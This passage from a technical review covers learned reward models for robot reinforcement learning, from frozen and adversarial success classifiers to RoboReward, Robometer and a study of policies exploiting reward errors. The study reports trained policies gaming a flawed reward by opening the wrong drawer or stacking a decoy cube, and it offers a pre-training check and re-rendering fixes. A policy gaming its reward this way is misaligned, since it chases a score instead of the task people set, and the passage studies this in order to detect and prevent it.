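| MEDAL++ | 1,000 frames from demonstrations | The robot's own recordings | Resets the scene about once an hour | 46% to 100% |
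| HIL-SERL | About 200 images | About 1,000 images | Corrects the robot's movements | Near 100% on almost all tasks |
| PAKT | About 1,500 images | About 3,000 images, including near misses | Corrects the robot's movements | 98% to 100% |

The systems with frozen classifiers had higher success rates, but they also had easier conditions. The operator supplied demonstrations of the task itself and corrected the robot during training. In PAKT, the robot also started each attempt with the part in its gripper. REBOOT's hand had no demonstrations of turning the object and had to learn this from the reward alone. None of REBOOT, MEDAL++, SERL and PAKT compares the two kinds of classifier on the same robot and task with the same human help.

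That help may explain why frozen classifiers worked so well here, although they failed all ten trials on each of Singh and colleagues' real-robot tasks. In HIL-SERL and PAKT, half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections, which include real successes. The critic therefore learns early that completing the task earns a reward, whereas a robot exploring without help may first reach a state that the classifier wrongly rewards. An operator who sees the robot heading for a wrong outcome can also steer it away. This explanation is an inference from how the systems work, and none of these projects tested it directly.

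**Human effort.** Collecting images takes little time with either recipe. Even PAKT's 4,500 images would take seven and a half minutes to record at ten frames per second. The frozen recipe requires more judgement because the operator has to predict the policy's failures and stage them in advance. The operator also has to watch the robot. PAKT needed 62% to 86% fewer total corrections than the HIL-SERL baseline, but these figures come from one trained operator.

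The adversarial recipe shifts human effort to before training. Collecting REBOOT's demonstrations for picking up all three objects took less than two hours in total, and the robot hand then practised unattended. But the robot needs more time to train: 5 to 6 hours for REBOOT's reported results and 10 to 30 hours for MEDAL++, compared with 1 to 2.5 hours for HIL-SERL.

**Stability.** A frozen classifier always gives the same reward for the same image, so the rewards in the replay buffer stay consistent. With VICE, the score of a real success falls towards 0.5 as the policy gets better at producing it, so the critic has to keep adjusting. REBOOT and MEDAL++ use regularisers and slow updates partly to keep this manageable. But a frozen classifier is stable only while the scene stays the same, as EvoHIL's lighting tests show.

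During training, VICE can correct a false positive without anyone having to notice it, so it is better suited to states that nobody predicted, such as a gripper blocking the camera. With a frozen classifier, a person has to notice the failure, add labelled images and retrain.

The frozen recipe has an advantage on near misses because its labels distinguish failures from successes. With VICE, only the goal images distinguish a fully seated module from a half-seated one, and strong regularisation may make the two harder to separate, as in the earlier example of the clip with one prong in place.

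Both recipes need new examples and a new classifier for each task. *Dexterous Manipulation from Images* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extended VICE to multi-stage tasks by training a separate classifier for each stage. The user supplied images of each intermediate result, such as the robot holding a kitchen brush, and labels for which stage to practise next. Another network learned from these labels to choose the stage that suited the current scene, so a robot that dropped the brush would try to grasp it again.

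After about 18 hours of unattended training, the robot succeeded at least 80% of the time in each stage of the brush task. Xu and colleagues point out that dividing a task this way also means no single classifier has to guide the robot through all of it. However, each stage needs its own set of goal images.

Adversarial classifiers are harder to combine with data from several tasks, because each one learns to classify everything outside its own goal images as failure. REBOOT avoids this by storing the rewards from earlier tasks, which used other objects, and so in effect freezes those classifiers. A classifier that is already frozen gives an old recording the same score whenever it is run, but it still recognises success only on the task it was trained on. Johannsmeier and Narang chose not to share one classifier across their four tasks because success looks too different in each.

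## General-purpose reward models and plausible failures, 2026

In 2026, two groups released reward models that judge a video of a robot's attempt against a written instruction, which avoids training a separate classifier for each task. Both groups started from a vision-language model, already trained on large collections of images and text. Their models need no goal images, but they must identify from the instruction which object the robot should have handled. Otherwise they may reward attempts in which the robot handled the wrong object, which are one kind of plausible failure.

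### RoboReward: one score per attempt

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models that score a video of a whole attempt from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the instruction has changed, 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and 5 means the task is complete. The team chose this scale after finding in simulation that policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned verdict of success or failure. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous score.

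Most of the training videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Lee and colleagues treated them all as successes, so a model trained on them alone could score every video 5 and never be wrong. They therefore created failure examples from the successes in two ways.

Counterfactual relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the same video counts as partial progress for an instruction to put the pepper on the shelf, and as no progress for an instruction to clean the pot. Language models propose the new instructions, and a vision-language model rejects those whose score does not fit the video. Clipping ends the video before the robot has finished, leaving the instruction unchanged. The team also added RoboArena, a set of human-scored real policy trials that includes natural failures.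 The final training set had 45,072 examples.

To test the effect of the artificial failures, the team trained the smaller of its two models (4 billion parameters) with and without them. It measured each version's mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores.

| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.81 |
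| Without clipped videos | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Without clipping or relabelling | 1.45 | 0.80 |

The artificial failures greatly reduced the error on the whole benchmark but made no difference on RoboArena. The procedure that generated them also generated many of the benchmark's failures, which people then checked, so part of the gain may come from the match between training and test examples.

The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest error of the 22 models compared, at 0.67. When it supplied the reward on a real arm, 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person supplied the reward. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% with a person's reward. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

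Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos and the success of the policy trained on it. They conclude that held-out accuracy is a good guide to usefulness in reinforcement learning. But they compared an untrained base model with several checkpoints of one reward model, on three simulated tasks. A half-trained model tends to be worse at everything, so the correlation is weak evidence that held-out accuracy predicts the usefulness of a well-trained model with one specific weakness.

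### Robometer: scores for every frame, and comparisons

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. For each frame, Robometer estimates progress, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also estimates the probability that the first fulfils the instruction better than the second.

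The training loss is the sum of one term for each output. In a successful demonstration with T frames, the progress target at frame t is t/T, and the success target is 0 until the last frame, where it is 1. A failed attempt has no obvious progress targets, because the robot may get closer to the goal and then move away again. The comparison avoids this problem because it requires knowing only that a demonstration is better than a failure. Liang and colleagues could therefore use failed recordings without labelling the frames.

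Robometer's negative examples come from three sources:

- **Failed or partly successful attempts**, which the training program pairs with better attempts at the same instruction.
- **Videos of other tasks**, for which the target progress is 0 throughout.
- **Rewound videos**, in which part of a demonstration runs backwards, so that an object seems to leave its goal. The progress targets fall accordingly.

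The team tested each source on recordings from scenes outside the training data. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a model ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the correct order and −1 if it reverses the order. The full model reached 0.64. The score fell to 0.48 without rewound videos, 0.56 without videos of other tasks, and 0.59 without the failed and partly successful attempts. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

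### RoboReward's false positives during online learning

Liang and colleagues then used each reward model to train a general-purpose robot policy on a real arm. The task was to take a bowl out of a cluttered dish rack and put it on the table, and the policy succeeded in 20% of attempts before training. The reward model's output also determined when an attempt counted as a success and ended. RoboReward (the smaller version) had to give a score of 5, and Robometer a success probability above 0.6. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, the policy trained with Robometer succeeded in 85% of trials and the one trained with RoboReward in 55%.

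The team also counted how often each model was right when it reported success during training.

| Reward model | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 |

Nearly nine out of ten attempts that RoboReward scored as successes were failures. It often gave the top score when the arm had picked up something other than the bowl, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the wrong behaviour. The policy's success rate still rose from 20% to 55%, so the improvement did not mean that the reward was sound.

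In a second task, the arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. The initial policy often dropped the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often gave this near miss a 5. Training with RoboReward left the success rate at 20%, while training with Robometer raised it to 70%.

These counts are small. Even with no errors among 18 reported successes, the true share of false reports could be as high as 15% (at the 95% confidence level). The two rows also probably describe different attempts, because each model judged the attempts of a policy it had helped to train. Liang and colleagues warn that their training data may not cover rare or subtle failures, and that Robometer cannot detect a weak grasp until its effects are visible.

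### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* tests Robometer on the same kind of failure that Robometer had avoided in the bowl task. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The simulator measured both distances directly, so the results do not depend on the reward model's judgement.

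The initial policy was a diffusion policy trained only on demonstrations. It produces each short sequence of movements by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. In each training run, the policy made 5,040 attempts and received Robometer's success probability for the last frame of each attempt as its reward. As a control, the team repeated the training with a ground-truth reward based on how far the middle drawer had opened. They tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions.

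Before training, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Training on either reward model made the policy better at the task but also more likely to open the wrong drawer. Training on the ground-truth reward increased only the success rate. Wrong-drawer failures increased in all five Robometer runs and in three more on a second machine.

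Luo and colleagues also tried the reward formula from the bowl experiment, which combines Robometer's progress score with its test for success. Wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points. On a separate set of drawer attempts, the success test accepted 89% of the wrong-object failures but 73% of the real successes. The same threshold of 0.6 had produced no false positives with the bowl, so a low error rate on one task does not guarantee a low rate on another.

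The policies behaved similarly on a physical arm with a matching cabinet. The team transferred them from simulation without further training and ran 120 trials for each condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-object failures differ by 14.2 points between the two trained groups, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. All the training took place in simulation, so the trials show that the learned behaviour carries over to a real robot, but they do not test training on rewards from real camera images. However, on videos of the initial policy's real trials, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the reward error also occurs on real images.

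The researchers changed the instruction for stored drawer videos to find out what Robometer had recognised. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, almost every score fell close to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer scored higher (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). Robometer had recognised the type of task but not which drawer the instruction named. This may be because its training videos of other tasks usually differ in much more than the choice of object, so the model could reject them without learning that distinction.

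### How a good overall AUROC hid the error

A developer would normally check that a reward model separates successes from failures before using it. On the initial policy's 512 drawer attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, meaning a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

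The overall figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure. If λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, then

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC(success against wrong-object) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(success against other)

The 512 attempts included 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so λ is 72/424, or 0.17. In most of the other failures the arm achieved little, and Robometer separated these from successes easily, with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall figure is therefore

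0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

If Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would be zero, but the overall AUROC would still be 0.76. Easy failures dominate the average, as in the earlier example of the almost-inserted part.

Results from a second drawer layout, with a different initial policy, came close to this extreme. Across nearly 21,000 attempts from that part of the study, the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.372, meaning Robometer usually scored attempts on the wrong drawer higher than successes. The overall AUROC was still 0.813.

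### Which outcomes training makes more common

Wrong-object failures increased in the first layout although Robometer scored successes slightly higher on average (0.64 against 0.61). Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about KL-regularised reinforcement learning, in which the policy loses reward for moving away from its starting point. The policy π maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

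where π₀ is the initial policy, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' distributions of attempts, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

For an attempt τ with reward r(τ), define a new distribution

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) over all possible attempts, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(τ) = β log(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

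β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Training therefore multiplies each attempt's initial probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results.

The drawer figures illustrate the effect on wrong-object failures. Initially, 17.2% of attempts were successes, 14.1% were wrong-object failures and 68.7% were other failures. Their mean rewards were 0.64, 0.61 and about 0.18 respectively, with the last calculated from the overall mean of 0.32. Suppose that every attempt gets exactly the mean reward for its outcome, and that β is 0.5.

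| Outcome | Initial share | exp(reward/0.5) | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.172 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.141 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.687 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, while other failures become less common. Under a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the average for all attempts, here 0.32. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they score higher than the mostly poor attempts they replace.

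The paired results from the second layout show the same shift. Across five Robometer runs, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes, and 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 changed from successes to wrong-object failures, and 50 from wrong-object failures to successes.

Luo and colleagues then dropped the simplifying assumption that reward is constant within each outcome. They reweighted all 512 initial attempts by their individual scores, choosing β to match the rise in reward that training had achieved. This predicted increases of 9.7 points for success and 7.2 for wrong-object failures. The measured increases, over all eight Robometer runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. They describe the formula as a first approximation for this kind of training, because it can only change how common existing behaviour is, whereas real training can also create new behaviour.

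The spread of scores within an outcome matters most when the penalty is weak. If every attempt with the same outcome earned the same reward, successes would eventually replace everything else, because their reward of 0.64 is the highest. But some wrong-object failures can score higher than any success. This effect appeared in a restricted experiment on the second layout, where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, strong optimisation raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and reduced successes from 12 to 4. A falling success rate would alert the developer, but the milder training in the main experiment gave no such warning.

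### Why a stronger penalty only slows the increase

Raising β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which might seem a safe way to limit exploitation. The same simplified calculation gives these shares for different penalties:

| β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | 64% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
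| 0.25 | 42% | 31% | 27% |

A stronger penalty reduces both increases together. The ratio of wrong-object failures to successes is

(0.141/0.172) × exp(−0.03/β)

which changes only from 0.81 at β = 2 to 0.73 at β = 0.25. No value in the table raises success without also raising wrong-object failures.

The measurements agree. In the second drawer layout, the team tested the Robometer policies after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds of training, as they moved steadily further from the initial policy. Success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points, and wrong-object failures by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points. Stopping early would have limited the damage only by giving up most of the improvement. (These runs limited the size of each update instead of using a fixed β, so they test the effect of distance from the initial policy, not the penalty itself.)

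A KL penalty can still be useful against failures that the initial policy hardly ever produces. Suppose a strange arm position makes up 0.01% of initial attempts and earns a reward of 0.95. At β = 0.5, the formula raises its share only to about 0.03%. This may help explain why a small penalty worked well with ensembles in Coste and colleagues' language-model experiments. By contrast, the initial policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts, so it could do this much more often without moving far from its initial behaviour.

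### When a wrong-object failure replaces a success

Luo and colleagues tested their explanation on a second simulated task, in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube, the decoy, lay nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by position rather than colour, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the target. The reward for stacking the decoy should therefore be compared with the reward for stacking the target, not with the average reward across all attempts.

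Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second of the two positions. Before training, the researchers predicted that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often if the decoy was in that position, but not if the target was. In a third setting, the target was in the first position and training alternated between a nearly red decoy and a blue one. Robometer distinguished the target from the blue decoy much better than from the nearly red one, so the researchers predicted an overall preference for the target's position.

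| Target's position | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Nearly red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Nearly red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct, and success rose to 88% and 84% in the two settings without an increase. In the middle row, decoy stacks had a mean reward of 0.52, so comparing them with the overall mean of 0.34 would have wrongly predicted an increase. Target stacks averaged 0.73 and replaced them.

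### A check before training

The same reasoning gives a test that a developer can run before any reinforcement learning:

1. Run the initial policy on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean reward of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

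On the drawer task, the comparison is with the mean of all attempts, because a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt. On the stacking task, the comparison is with the successful stacks. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person could label the videos.

The check was correct in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the whole policy, predicting an increase in five and no increase in four. They made seven of these predictions before training and worked out the other two afterwards. The nine studies cover only two tasks, though, and several share the same initial policy.

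Someone also has to decide in advance which failures to label. The check would not reveal a type of failure that nobody thought to label separately, or one that the initial policy never produced. For the drawer task, the developer would need to know that opening the wrong drawer was a likely mistake. An operator who collects hard negatives for a single-task classifier faces a similar problem.

### Re-rendering the scene

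If the check predicts an increase, the developer has to change the reward. Luo and colleagues first tried subtracting an attempt's score under the instruction to open the top drawer from its score under the instruction to open the middle one. This made the ranking worse, because Robometer did not connect either instruction with the correct drawer.

Their fix removes the evidence that leads to the false reward. After an attempt, the program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames Robometer uses. It puts every object the instruction does not name back in its initial position and leaves the robot and the named objects where they were. It then renders the frames again for Robometer to score. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer back in its original position and the middle drawer still closed.

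On the initial drawer attempts, re-rendering lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The mean for successes stayed at 0.61. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-object failures, and three training runs confirmed this. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 (± 3.7), about the same as with the ground-truth reward.

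In the stacking arrangement where training on Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks to 69%, the re-rendered reward reduced them to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, drawer policies trained on re-rendered rewards opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and the success rates were almost the same.

Two controls support the explanation. In the first, the team rendered the frames again without moving any objects back. Wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks, so the benefit did not come from the second rendering. The second control set the reward to zero whenever an object not named in the instruction had moved more than 1 mm. This rule was too strict for the drawer task, because the initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training with the rule reduced successes from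 88 to 25 out of 512.

The method needs a simulator that can restore and change the scene, so a robot that learns entirely in the real world could not use it in this form. It also needs a list of the objects that the instruction names. The re-rendered frames hide damage to other objects, so a robot that knocked over a glass while opening the correct drawer would lose no reward. The tests covered one drawer task and one stacking task, with three training runs each, and only the drawer policies ran on a physical robot.

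Another fix is to train on labelled failures. The team trained a small classifier for the second drawer layout on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled, including attempts by policies previously trained on learned rewards. It gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.05, below the overall mean of 0.12. In six runs that used this classifier as the reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying its score by Robometer's gave similar results. However, the classifier worked for only one task, so using it gives up the main advantage of a general-purpose model.

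### Would a smoother reward model help?

Luo and colleagues did not test mixup, gradient penalties, label smoothing or any other way of smoothing the reward model. Their results suggest that smoothing would not repair this error, but this is an inference.

In the simplest case, smoothing would pull every score towards the middle, replacing a reward r with a + br, where b is between 0 and 1. The training formula would then multiply each attempt's probability by

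exp((a + br)/β) = exp(a/β) × exp(r/(β/b))

The first factor is the same for every attempt, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. This leaves the original formula with β/b in place of β. If b is 0.8, for example, a penalty of 0.5 acts like one of 0.625. Wrong-object failures would still score above average, so they would increase, but more slowly.

Real regularisers do not change all scores in this uniform way. One could happen to lower the scores of wrong-object failures more than other scores, and only an experiment could rule that out. But none of them gives the model information about which drawer the instruction means. The two repairs that worked did, one through labelled outcomes and one by removing the other drawer's movement from the images. Luo and colleagues recommend training future reward models on examples in which a robot performs the same action on another object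 in the same scene, but they have not tested whether this would be enough.
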